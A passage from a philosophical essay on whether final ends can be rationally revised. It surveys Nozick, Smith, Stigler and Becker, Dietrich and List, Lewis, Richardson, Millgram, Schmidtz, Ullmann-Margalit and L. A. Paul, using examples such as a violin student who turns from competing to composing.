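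The agent can also deny that she is back where she started. She might say that winning after having tried composing is a different life from winning without having tried it. If she may always split her options like this, she never violates transitivity. John Broome, in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1999), argues that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to limit rationality to consistency. Transitivity can constrain her only if we count some distinctions as irrational to care about, and in doing that we are already judging the content of her preferences.

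*Aptness and means-end coherence* (Williams 2023, not Bernard Williams) also defends consistency, and explains what is wrong with incoherence even when no trader exploits it. The paper proves for finite cases that if someone's desires violate the norms of causal decision theory, she could have had other desires closer to her actual values. The argument assumes that her sensibility has already fixed those values, so it offers no criticism of the sensibility.

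### Nozick's further conditions

In *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick proposed constraints on preferences that go beyond the standard axioms. One is that a person should not have a goal if she knows that no feasible route, however long, leads to it. She should also want the preconditions for making any choices, such as staying alive, unless she has a particular reason not to. And if she prefers x to y, she should have a reason for the preference or a reason not to give it up. Otherwise, she should be willing to switch to preferring y for a small gain.

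The condition about feasible routes only removes goals. The condition about preconditions also adds some, since a person who had never thought about staying alive would come to want to stay alive. But the goals it adds are useful for almost any end she might have, so they are new means more than new final ends.

The condition about switching targets arbitrary preferences, but it is easy to meet. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, can say that switching would lead him to choose mild pain on Wednesdays over agony on Tuesdays, which he doesn't want to do. Anyone who cares much about a preference can defend it in the same way. Nozick himself conceded that philosophers still had no adequate theory of rational goals with which to answer Hume's remark about the scratched finger.

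### Smith's search for a unified set of desires

Michael Smith's proposal in *The Moral Problem* (1994) goes further, because it can give someone a new final end. Suppose a woman wants to relieve her brother's pain, her neighbour's and her dog's, each for its own sake. Smith thinks she can ask whether her desires are systematically justifiable, meaning whether they would fit into a more coherent and unified set. She might find that a general desire to relieve suffering would explain and support all three, and acquire it for that reason. She would then want to relieve suffering for its own sake, not as a means to satisfying the old desires, and would have a reason to help strangers.

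This standard also counts against the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, since a concern for pain that covers the whole week is more unified than one with an unexplained gap. The objection doesn't depend on his indifference frustrating something else he wants.

But more than one general desire would unify the woman's concerns. She could equally adopt a desire that nobody close to her should suffer, which also covers her brother, her neighbour and her dog but gives her no reason to help strangers. She could prefer the wider desire because strangers' pain is just as bad, but then she would be judging what matters, not how well her desires fit together. Smith believed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Street's example of a coherent Caligula, whose desires are all organised around making others suffer, suggests that unity alone will not produce this convergence.

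### Wanting to want something

People also have preferences about their own preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. He contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person with a free will, and he allowed that a wanton could reason very well about means. So he did not claim that practical rationality requires desires about one's own desires.

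The psychologist Keith Stanovich includes second-order desires in the theory of rationality. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) he argues that people should examine their first-order desires and try to make their first-order and second-order desires agree. The second-order desire should not automatically prevail. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to want to turn Jim in, and most readers think he should give up the belief. As with the money pump, the conflict is a reason to change one of the attitudes, but it doesn't determine which one.

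Second-order preferences can at least point to a particular new end. A man who is bored by music may wish that he loved it. If he wishes this because his friends are all musicians, he is choosing a final end for the sake of another end, as Kate did when she settled on surgery. If he wishes it for its own sake, the wish is already one of his final ends, and we can ask whether he has any good reason for that wish. A third-order preference would only raise the same question again. Changing one's wants to fit a higher-order preference can also go very badly, as it did for Bob, who rewrote his own wants until only survival was left.

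### The claim that tastes never change

*What preferences do you want?*, a commentary from the American Institute for Economic Research, points out that asking someone what she wants to want makes no sense in traditional economics, because economists treat preferences as fixed. It adds that nobody really thinks this assumption describes people accurately.

The most ambitious defence of the assumption is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker prefer to compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If tastes are this stable and uniform, economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices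 and incomes, never by changes in taste.

They get this result by distinguishing what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household combines a concert ticket with time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call music appreciation, and the utility function covers only such products, not the ticket itself. If a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening and an experienced listener gets three, a unit takes the novice an hour and the experienced listener twenty minutes. A person who has heard a lot of good music will "consume" more appreciation because each unit now takes her less time, although she values it exactly as she always did.

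Heroin has the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, and each use makes later euphoria more expensive to produce. If his demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its cost rises, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. On this account his tastes have not changed, even though he seems to have developed a taste for heroin.

One can treat final ends the same way. Perhaps the violin student always wanted to be absorbed in music, and three years of training made composing an easier route to absorption than competing. Or perhaps she learned that winning was less satisfying than she had expected. Either way, her apparent change of goal was a change in her skills or beliefs, and her deeper goal stayed the same. If every case is like this, goal revision never happens, and the two sides have nothing to disagree about.

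### When a deeper goal explains something

We can always find a deeper goal afterwards. If the student had taken up cheese-making, we could have said that she had always wanted to practise a craft, and if she had joined a convent, that she had always wanted discipline. Because we could find a deeper goal for any outcome, finding one doesn't explain the outcome that occurred.

A reasonable test is whether someone could have stated the deeper goal before the change. Suppose the student told a friend at seventeen that she competed because nothing else absorbed her so completely, and that she would stop if something else ever did. The friend could have predicted that she would drop competitions for composing. In that case she was wrong to count winning as a final end, and she changed only her means. If nobody could have stated such a goal beforehand, it is better to say that she lost one final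 end and gained another.

Stating the goal in advance isn't quite enough, since anyone could have said that she wanted a good life. The statement must also rule out some of the things she might later have done.

Stigler and Becker's own examples do fairly well on this test in some respects. They suggest that people who follow fashions want social distinction. They admit this sounds "somewhat circular", but it leads them to expect fashions mainly in goods that are visible and don't last long, so more in furniture than in housing, and none in car pistons. Their theory of addiction also implies that a tax will cut consumption less for a harmful addiction, such as heroin, than for a beneficial one, such as good music.

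They are less successful at explaining the kind of change that matters here. They say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their theory describes how a habit grows once someone has it, but nobody could use it to predict which habit a person will acquire.

They also don't claim to have shown that tastes are really fixed. They say their thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views by which gives more useful results. That is a sensible way to choose a method in economics, but an assumption that helps predict what people buy can still be false about what they care about.

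The other half of Stigler and Becker's thesis, that tastes are much the same in everyone, has been tested more directly. In a study that borrows their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. They found considerable differences between people at any one time. Stigler and Becker could attribute these to differences in skills and circumstances, but then they should be able to say which ones.

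### Why learning can't explain every change

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give examples of changes that don't look like learning. A capitalist businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences becomes close to a new neighbour of a different racial background and gives those preferences up. The businessman may have learned something from the crash, but information doesn't seem to explain the whole change satisfactorily, since he presumably already knew that he would die one day and that other people needed help.

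A companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010), adds some formal reasons for doubt. An agent who learns by the standard rules of probability can become more confident only of outcomes to which she already gave some chance, so she cannot come to care about a possibility that had never occurred to her. Such learning also narrows the possibilities without reopening them, which makes it hard to explain why some people switch back and forth between two sets of preferences. One could handle these cases by giving the agent stable preferences over an enormous number of very detailed outcomes, but it isn't plausible that people have so many preferences.

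Their most persuasive case is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who won't go into a bar. He expects that once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will come to the fore and reverse his present preference against drinking. If his fundamental preferences were stable and only new information could change his mind, he would have no reason to protect himself from what he might learn in there. (How someone should choose when she expects her values to change is a problem in its own right.)

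### A model in which preferences change

In Dietrich and List's model, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of her options are *motivationally salient*, meaning that they matter to her at the time. They illustrate this with four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy.

| What matters to the agent | How she ranks the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
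| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie for first place |
| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie for first place |
| Neither | All four tie |

Someone who has had gallstones might stop caring whether food is rich and start caring whether it is healthy. Her ranking of particular foods then changes, even if she has learned nothing new about them.

All four rankings of the cakes come from a single ordering of properties, in which having both is best, followed by health alone, sweetness alone, and neither. Dietrich and List call this ordering the *weighing relation*. They prove that such a relation exists whenever the agent's preferences meet two conditions, provided that her possible sets of salient properties are suitably structured. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, her preference between two options stays the same when a property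 that neither has becomes salient.

The weighing relation stays fixed while preferences change, so it can look like another deeper goal. Dietrich and List accept that one could redescribe it as a stable preference over options *as the agent perceives them*, and think we may need psychology to choose between the two descriptions. The test for deeper goals applies here too. If the businessman had always given generously when someone's need was vivid to him, an observer could have worked out his weighing relation before the crash and predicted roughly what he would do if such needs were always on his mind. If the only evidence for the relation is what he did afterwards, citing it explains no more than saying that his values changed.

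The model can be tested. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort her options into no more than eight tiers, because three properties can be present or absent in only eight combinations. Finding nine tiers would refute that version of the theory.

Dietrich and List's account does not show whether a change of preference was rational, but it allows philosophers to add requirements about which properties ought to matter and how an agent ought to weigh them. Parfit's man treats falling on a Tuesday as a salient property of pain, and the two formal conditions allow him to. Requiring that the day of the week not matter would rule this out, but a rationalist would have to defend that requirement on other grounds.

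Theirs is one of several models of this kind. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, survey them and add their own.

### Whether evidence should change utilities

In standard decision theory, an agent who gets new evidence updates her probabilities and leaves her utilities unchanged. Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, notes that the formal theory doesn't require this. She could instead keep her probabilities fixed and update her utilities. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote him as finding it puzzling that the literature has neglected even the possibility.

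In the penicillin example, for instance, the patient's chance of living with the drug was 0.9, and her living had a utility of 1. Suppose the sibling learns that the penicillin is old. Ordinarily we would lower the chance of living with it to, say, 0.5, so that giving it has an expected utility of 0.5. But we could instead leave the chance at 0.9 and lower the utility of *living after taking penicillin* to about 0.56. Since 0.9 × 0.56 is also about 0.5, the sibling would make the same choice about whether to give the drug.

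The second description sounds absurd, because evidence about a drug shouldn't make anyone care less about a life it saves. We could also distinguish the two descriptions by looking at the sibling's other choices. Someone could offer the sibling a small bet that pays out if the patient takes the penicillin and lives. If the sibling's probability has fallen, they will treat the odds as even. If their utility has fallen instead, they will still treat the odds as nine to one in favour, assuming the money is worth the same to them whether or not the patient lives. So a change of belief and a change of goal can be different even if they lead to the same choice in one situation.

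Vassend argues that there is no justification for updating beliefs but not desires in the light of evidence. An obvious objection is that evidence bears on what is true, and desires, as Hume said, aren't true or false. But evidence can also bear on an agent's beliefs about what is good. If rational desires had to match those beliefs, learning something could require an agent to change a final end, even if the change served no deeper end.

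David Lewis argued that the simplest version of this idea, which he called *Desire as Belief*, is inconsistent with decision theory. It says that a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she is confident that it would be good. Lewis also assumed that learning that something will happen doesn't change how much she wants it. Together these imply that learning it will happen can't change her confidence that it would be good.

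Suppose the violin student is 50 per cent confident that she will take up composing and 50 per cent confident that it would be good if she did, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25 per cent. A teacher she trusts tells her that at least one of the two is true. That rules out the combination in which both are false, and the remaining three now have a probability of one third each. Her confidence that composing would be good is now two thirds. But if she supposes that she *will* compose, only two combinations remain, and her confidence that it would be good is one half. The rule requires these two figures to be equal, so she now violates it after learning something in an ordinary way.

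If Lewis's assumption holds, this rules out one exact formula, but some of his critics reject the assumption. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that Humeans and their opponents might both want some version of the thesis to be true. On this view, the issue is whether rationality requires a particular relationship between what an agent desires and what she believes about its value. If it does, the student would be irrational to go on caring only about winning once she became convinced that composing is worth more. She would still need a way to find out which is worth more.

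## How people reason about final ends

Many philosophers, often citing Aristotle, have thought that the violin student can't find out by deliberating whether composing is worth more than winning. In a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that one translation heads *We deliberate on what we can do*, Aristotle says that nobody deliberates about things they can't change, such as the solstices, and that nobody deliberates about ends either. A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing his patients as given and deliberates about how to achieve it.

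This is a fair description of a doctor at work, but not of one who wonders whether to give up medicine. In *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued against Aristotle's view that we deliberate about means rather than ends. He held that once someone has settled on an end, finding the means is a theoretical question about what causes what, so genuinely practical deliberation must be about ends. Suppose a drug would cure a patient's infection quickly but might damage her hearing. The doctor can look up how fast the drug works and how often it damages hearing. He deliberates when he asks how much her hearing matters compared with a quick recovery.

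An instrumentalist can reply that if the doctor already gives hearing and recovery fixed weights, he is only calculating what those weights imply, and his utility function stays the same. Kolnai's point supports goal revision only if the doctor has no fixed weights or changes them as he deliberates.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, defends Aristotle by reading him more broadly. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is closer to "what is towards the end", and Wiggins thinks it covers two relations. Some things are towards an end because they cause it, as a cloak causes warmth. Others are part of achieving it, as a walk with old friends might be part of a good holiday. Someone who wants a good holiday, or a good life, has to decide what it would consist in before she can look for ways to get it. According to Wiggins, Aristotle saw this as an intellectual problem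 and assigned it to practical wisdom. Wiggins also cites Aristotle's remark that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. The remark makes sense if a self-indulgent man's choices show that he has a mistaken idea of the end, but it would be odd if choices concerned only means.

Scholars dispute this reading. Aristotle also wrote that virtue makes the goal right while practical wisdom takes care of what leads to it, which suggests that people get their goals from their characters and not by deliberating. *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?* (Crifasi, 1998) replies to Wiggins by suggesting that Aristotle can be interpreted as having a single highest end in mind. Practical wisdom would still matter a good deal, because circumstances affect whether and how a person can achieve that end.

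Whatever Aristotle meant, Schmidtz denies that deliberating about the parts of an end is the same as deliberating about the end itself. A man choosing a tie to go with his suit may never ask whether he should wear the suit. The objection works for suits because everyone knows roughly what a suit is before choosing a tie. It is weaker for an end like living well. If one person decides that living well consists in prayer and another that it consists in making money, they share little except the phrase, and it seems artificial to insist that they have the same final end and differ only about means.

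### Making an end more definite

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to deducing actions from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. He points out that the ends people start with need not be absolute. Someone who wants to be a good daughter doesn't usually think that every one of her acts must serve this end, so she has room to adjust it when it conflicts with another. Suppose the violin student, now a composer, wants to be a good daughter. She might reason like this:

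1. She finds a conflict. Her parents want her at home every weekend, and weekends are her only time for composing.
2. She makes one of the ends more definite. She decides that being a good daughter means helping her parents when they need her, not doing whatever they ask.
3. She checks how well this fits with her other ends. She wants her family to be close, and she blames her brother for turning up only in emergencies, so the new version fits badly.
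4. She tries again. Being a good daughter now means visiting once a month as well as whenever her parents need her, which leaves most weekends free.

The monthly visits are now part of what being a good daughter means to the student. She didn't deduce this from the idea of a good daughter, and the visits don't cause her to be one. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* also gives a role to trained perception, since a person has to notice which of her ends a situation affects. If the student hadn't noticed that her mother was lonely, her first version might have seemed to fit well.

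Richardson expects critics to call this a "purely verbal victory". They could agree that people deliberate about ends in this sense but deny that such deliberation can be rational. He answers with the standard of best fit, which is a real constraint because it counts against the student's first version. But several specifications may fit equally well. The student could instead have decided to write only short pieces on weekday evenings and gone home every weekend. Fit also depends on the ends a person already has, so a cruel man could meet the standard quite well by specifying his cruelty so that it never interfered with his career.

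The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that rational choice between conflicting ends requires a common measure of their value. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, Garver reports Richardson's reply that Sidgwick wrongly assumed the most authoritative judgements must also be the most general. The student may be surer that she shouldn't leave her sick father alone than of any theory about what makes a life good. She can use that concrete judgement to test a more general end, and doesn't have to derive the judgement from one.

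Whether specification ever replaces a final end depends on how strictly we define specification. On Richardson's formal definition, roughly, anything that satisfies the more specific end must also satisfy the original. In the earlier case, the student decided that the winning she cared about was playing well. If she plays superbly and comes second, she has achieved her new end but hasn't won. So by this definition she replaced her end instead of specifying it, unless "winning" was always her loose word for some other kind of success. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) discusses specification as a way of keeping an ethical theory's later development connected to its foundations, which specification can hardly do if it is free to replace them.

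Still, a long series of specifications can come close to replacing the original end. The student might decide that she needs to visit only when she is free, then only when she isn't in the middle of a piece, then only when she feels like it. Each version is narrower than the last, until very little is left of being a good daughter. The definition of specification alone doesn't prevent this, so she has to notice that the result fits badly with other things she cares about.

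In *Ultimate ends*, Richardson (1994) extends his account to the end at the top of the hierarchy. He uses long fictional examples, partly to answer the suspicion that only philosophers think about ultimate ends. His characters start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and he accepts that this raises a suspicion of circularity. That suspicion matters little if he wants to show only that such deliberation is possible, but it would matter more if he wanted to show that people with quite different commitments should reach the same conclusion.

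He also denies that justification has to stop at any particular end. In a passage Garver quotes, he writes that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". Garver warns that some people won't welcome this. Someone who defends an end by reasoning today may find it overturned by better reasoning tomorrow, so she may feel safer not defending it at all.

Richardson's account of deliberation covers more than specification. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing as he sees more of medicine. He replaces one end with another that he now thinks better. Fit with his other ends may explain part of this, since a doctor's hours might clash with his wish for a quiet family life. But if he comes to like the law for its own sake, and nothing else he wanted gave him a reason to choose it, fit doesn't explain its appeal. He seems to have learned something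 about the two professions.

### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) gives an account of this kind of learning. In practical induction, a person draws general conclusions about what matters from particular experiences of things as good or bad, much as in ordinary induction she draws general conclusions about the world from particular observations. Suppose the violin student wins three competitions and feels flat the morning after each one. She then spends three evenings composing a string quartet and forgets to eat each time. She concludes that composing is worth doing for its own sake and that winning is worth much less than she thought.

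Pleasure serves as observation here, but people can also learn what matters from testimony. A friend who knows the student well might tell her that she would love composing, and she might reasonably believe him before writing any music.

Millgram's argument for practical induction appeals to the unity of agency, which makes someone a single agent instead of a collection of competing urges. New situations keep arising in which a person's ends conflict or give her no guidance. Without practical induction, which is learning from experience how much things matter, she has no way to work out a single response. The argument is only as strong as the claim that agents must be unified. Millgram thinks it may be reasonable to doubt that a person must be unified over time, though less so to doubt that she must be unified at a given moment. That concession is slightly awkward because learning from experience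 takes time.

An instrumentalist would describe the student's discovery differently. Fehige holds that, roughly, a person desires something if the thought of it would please her when she imagined it fully and vividly. On this definition, the student's pleasure at the thought of composing shows that she wants to compose, but it isn't evidence that composing is worth wanting. If the same thought would have pleased her at seventeen, she wanted to compose all along and has only discovered that about herself.

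We can't tell from the student's behaviour alone which description is right. The two differ more clearly when pleasure is misleading. Fehige considers a woman who is enthusiastic about something only because she has taken a drug, and suggests asking what would please her in a cool hour, when she is sober. He can refine his definition like this because he is deciding what "desire" should mean. On Millgram's account, the woman has made a bad observation, as if she had judged colours under a red lamp, and she could also be wrong in a cool hour. An instrumentalist won't accept this, because it assumes that people can be right or wrong about ends.

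Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, could also correct himself through practical induction. Every time he is in agony on a Tuesday, he finds it as bad as agony on a Wednesday. If people can learn from experience what matters, he has all the evidence he needs, and his failure to learn from it is a failure of reasoning. On an instrumentalist account, he can learn from experience what the pain will be like, but this gives him no reason to care about it in advance.

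Unlike specification, practical induction can plainly replace one final end with another. But people often have to choose ends before they have any experience of them.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career, chooses surgery although she has never performed an operation. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery, because people give birth to final ends by achieving maieutic ones. Finding someone to love is another maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to care about someone in particular.

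If Kate chose surgery to have a career, surgery may seem to be only an instrumental end. Schmidtz answers with his distinction between reasons for *choosing* an end and reasons for *pursuing* it. His example is his own love of writing. He may have cultivated it because it would help him get a job at a research university, but it would be strange to think he couldn't still want to write after he retired.

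We can test whether an end is merely instrumental by asking whether we would still have reason to pursue it without the further end it serves. If Kate became a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. Her goal of settling on a career also disappears, because she achieves it as soon as she settles on surgery, but her reasons for being a surgeon survive. She may still value having a career without pursuing one, just as a driver values a parked car and would have to chase it only if the brake failed and it rolled away.

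A harder case is the very general end of finding things to live for, which Kate may never finish achieving. Perhaps she pursues surgery, and even loves her husband, for the sake of that end. Schmidtz asks us to imagine that her husband dies. If he had mattered to her only as someone to live for, she could look for a replacement. She can't, because her love for him no longer depends on the purpose that first led her to look for a husband.

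Schmidtz claims only that final ends acquired in this way can be "rational as choices, not as ends per se". Suppose a billionaire offers a poor man a fortune to become devoted to counting blades of grass. The man has an excellent reason to acquire this end if he can, but the offer doesn't make counting grass more worthwhile. Yehezkel (2017), in *A Defence of a Rationalist Conception of Practical Reason*, makes the stronger claim that agents can use reason to approve or reject final ends themselves. Schmidtz's argument gives that claim little support.

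Schmidtz offers ways to compare possible ends, though he doesn't think there is a recipe for choosing them. The main one is to ask how much an end would give a person to live for. Coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger goal would only overwhelm her. The end should also suit the person's talents and be hard enough to absorb her. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so the guitar can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A man who wants to be high on drugs for its own sake would become less able to pursue other goals or care about them. Even a perfectly contented chess grandmaster may have less to live for than he could have had, if years of chess have weakened his capacity to find anything else important.

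These are criticisms of final ends, and they go further than most instrumentalists would expect. But they all concern what an end does for the person who has it, not whether the end is worth pursuing. Most of them wouldn't apply to a torturer who found his work skilled, absorbing and important.

When no option stands out, Schmidtz thinks it can be rational for Kate to pick one anyway and hope to grow into it. (Agnes Callard's theory of aspiration treats growing into new values as a form of learning.) Similarly, if a man needs a car and no model is clearly best, at some point going without a car is worse for him than buying a slightly inferior one.

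Schmidtz explains how people gain final ends better than he explains how they give them up. If Kate, a surgeon, tires of surgery, she regains the goal of settling on a career and can choose again. She might also judge that another career would give her more to live for. But a devoted surgeon doesn't keep asking how much surgery gives her to live for, so the devotion that makes an end final also makes it harder to reconsider.

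### From survival to something to live for, and back

Kate's choice of surgery served something she already wanted, so anyone who accepts the regress argument will ask what justified wanting that. Schmidtz responds with three models, each of which extends the one before:

1. Kate chooses surgery in order to settle on a career, and settling on a career is one way of finding things to live for. She simply has the end of finding things to live for, and nothing further justifies it.
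2. Having things to live for strengthens her will to survive, which makes her more likely to survive. So finding things to live for serves survival, and survival is the end that nothing further justifies.
3. Once she has things to live for, she needs to stay alive to pursue them. Survival now serves her final ends, and no end in the chain lacks a justification.

He goes beyond the second model because the will to survive varies in strength, and he thinks it will decay unless people find something to survive for. But people who want to survive usually want to protect that desire. If Ulysses expects the Sirens to destroy his desire for broccoli, he can plan to eat something else, but if he expects them to destroy his desire to survive, he binds himself to the mast. Similarly, someone who wants to survive has a reason to look for things that will keep her wanting to.

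The third model is circular. Arguing in a circle is usually a mistake, but Schmidtz thinks his circle is harmless because its links have empirical content. Given human psychology, having things to live for helps people survive, and surviving certainly helps them pursue those things. He adds that justifying every link justifies the whole chain.

The circle also looks less suspicious once we put its stages in order. Kate's bare wish to survive comes first and leads her to find things to live for, which then give her new reasons to survive, so no end has to support itself at a single moment. But the original problem returns, because nothing yet justified her wish to survive when she first looked for something to live for. If an unjustified end can't justify anything, her early choices had no justification, and the reasons she acquired later came too late to justify them. Schmidtz accepts that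 nobody's ends can be thoroughly justified at the start, and holds that they can become so over time. That position is reasonable, but it mostly rejects the idea behind the regress argument rather than refuting it.

The same circular reasoning can also support cruel ends. Street's coherent Caligula lives for cruelty, which gives him a reason to stay alive, and staying alive lets him go on being cruel. Each step in his reasoning is as good as Kate's. So although the circle needn't involve a mistake in reasoning, it gives nobody a reason to prefer Kate's ends to Caligula's.

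Schmidtz concedes that the argument doesn't apply to someone with no desire to live, unless another desire takes its place. He suggests that a desire to be happy or to avoid boredom might serve. Some people who don't care about survival still badly want something to live for, and the first model applies to them because it starts from that want. But a person with no such desire gets no reason from any of the three models. Practical induction might still help her, since a good experience could teach her that something matters even if she wanted nothing from it beforehand.

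### Whether anything has to stay fixed

Harry Frankfurt holds that a person can't effectively consider what her final ends should be unless she already cares about some things, because otherwise she would have no basis for preferring one answer to another. Schmidtz largely agrees. He thinks ends people never chose, such as survival and being good at what they do, provide a fairly stable basis for assessing new ones. In his view, a person needs a reason to reject such an end but not to have it.

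He argues that this basis need not be permanent. People can leave a starting point behind, as a rocket leaves its launching pad or an adult outgrows childhood. People's characters also change slowly as their choices become habits, so what is fixed when Kate makes a particular decision may partly result from earlier decisions. Frankfurt himself allowed that fixed cares can change.

They therefore disagree less than it first appears. A person deliberating about her ends must hold some of her cares fixed, but it doesn't follow that she must hold any one care fixed every time. In Richardson's procedure, too, the student keeps most of her ends steady while she adjusts one. She could rely on her love of music when she decides to give up competitions, and twenty years later rely on her love of her children when she decides to give up music. By fifty she might have replaced every final end she had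 at seventeen, with a reason for each change. But those reasons would have come from different cares at different times, so they wouldn't show that she had any reason at seventeen to welcome the result.

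## Goal change as a process separate from rational choice

Even if the violin student had a reason for every change in her final ends, her reasoning may not have caused those changes. On the separate-process view, they came from a process distinct from the reasoning she uses to pursue her ends. How strong a claim this is depends on what "distinct" means.

Calling goal change a separate process from rational choice might mean only that the two have different inputs. A plan for winning competitions draws on beliefs about teachers and judges, while a loss of interest in winning may begin with boredom or a friend's example. But planning a meal and planning a journey also have different inputs, and nobody calls them separate processes. A more interesting claim is that goal change and rational choice are judged by different standards. A plan for winning is good if it is likely to lead to winning.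 On Millgram's account of learning what matters, a student who loses interest in winning does well if she comes to value what is worth valuing, whatever she wanted before. The strongest claim is that goal change involves no reasoning at all, as when a brain injury changes what someone cares about, or when one of a person's drives overpowers the others, which Nietzsche thought was common.

Kate's choice of surgery looks like a counterexample to all of these claims, since she used ordinary means-end reasoning to satisfy a maieutic end. But deciding on surgery is different from coming to care about it for its own sake. Kate might decide in an afternoon and come to care only after years of operating on people. So a defender of the view can say that her reasoning selected the end and some other process gave it to her. The best test cases are ones where a person knowingly does something that will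 change what she wants.

### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1985) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works well for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls the very large decisions *opting*. A person opts when she makes a choice that she knows at the time is irreversible and likely to transform her core beliefs and desires. The option she rejects also stays on her mind, and she may measure the success of her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person choosing between becoming a concert pianist and a mathematician.

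We might expect people to be especially rational about such decisions because so much is at stake. Ullmann-Margalit argues that the usual standard of rationality doesn't fully apply to them:

1. A rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given her beliefs.
2. Each option in a case of opting would give her a new set of beliefs and desires.
3. She can't know in advance what the new set will be.
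4. So she must choose on the basis of her present set, although she will judge her later actions on the basis of another, which she can't now consult.

The third step needs defending, because decision theorists can often predict changes of mind. If new evidence changes some of a person's probabilities, they have rules for calculating the rest from her old ones. Ullmann-Margalit replies that opting changes how a person assigns such values. She compares it to a gestalt switch, in which someone who has been seeing a vase in a drawing suddenly sees two faces.

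She doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, since there may be no rational way to opt. They can also behave reasonably by breaking a big decision into small, reversible ones. Somebody unsure about marrying can live with her partner first, and an academic offered a post abroad can ask to teach there for a term.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. Living with someone for a year is quite likely to change what a person wants from a relationship. If it does, she will assess the trial at the end by different desires from the ones she had at the beginning.

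Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting from two other ways people's lives change direction. In *converting*, a person knows that her life is about to change but doesn't feel she has a choice, and comes to see her old life as wrong. Causes and motives drive the change more than reasons do. A formal change of religion need not be a conversion in this sense. Heine and Mahler, for example, became Christians to remove obstacles to their careers. In *drifting*, a person knows she is making decisions but never sees that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites research by Irving Janis and Leon Mann on people who entered careers and marriages by small steps, each committing them a little further.

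Drifting is a difficult case for the separate-process view, because every step a drifter takes may be a well-reasoned choice of means. She takes a second shift at a restaurant to pay the rent, then a promotion because she is already there most evenings, and ten years later the restaurant is what she lives for. She never reasoned about whether to make it her life, but it is hard to identify a second process that changed her goal. Perhaps becoming attached to what one does every day is such a process, but if so, it depended on her ordinary reasoning to choose what she did every day.

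A dramatic change of behaviour is not always a change of ends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who feels drawn to call for a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still values facing death without religious comfort, and that terror is interfering with the way his values usually guide his actions. Brenda, by contrast, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, while she still expects to live for many years. When a car accident then leaves her dying and she calls for a priest, she seems to be acting on values she really has. Both changes are sudden and involve little argument, but on this reading only Brenda has revised her goals.

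### What a person can't know before she chooses

L. A. Paul studies what someone can know about a new life before living it, and her main example is the choice of whether to have a first child. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, she argues that prospective parents can't follow the usual advice, which is to imagine what having a child would be like for them, decide how much they would value it, and compare that with remaining childless. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and *personally transformative* if it substantially changes her core preferences. Having a child may well be both, and in *Transformative Experience* Paul calls the resulting problem "doubly serious". The prospective parent doesn't know what the experience will be like, and so doesn't know how it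 will change her preferences.

Paul argues that people cannot rationally decide to have a child if they have never had one and choose by imagining how it would feel. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul limits her claim to these cases. She suggests that such people instead ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become as parents, and value the discovery for its own sake.

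One response is that a person can rely on other people's reports. If half of those who switch from competing to composing love it and half regret it, the student can assign probabilities to how much she would value composing, as she does to the weather. Paul worries that someone who chooses a life from statistics about strangers is no longer choosing authentically, from her own point of view. That might be a loss, but it doesn't seem to make the choice irrational.

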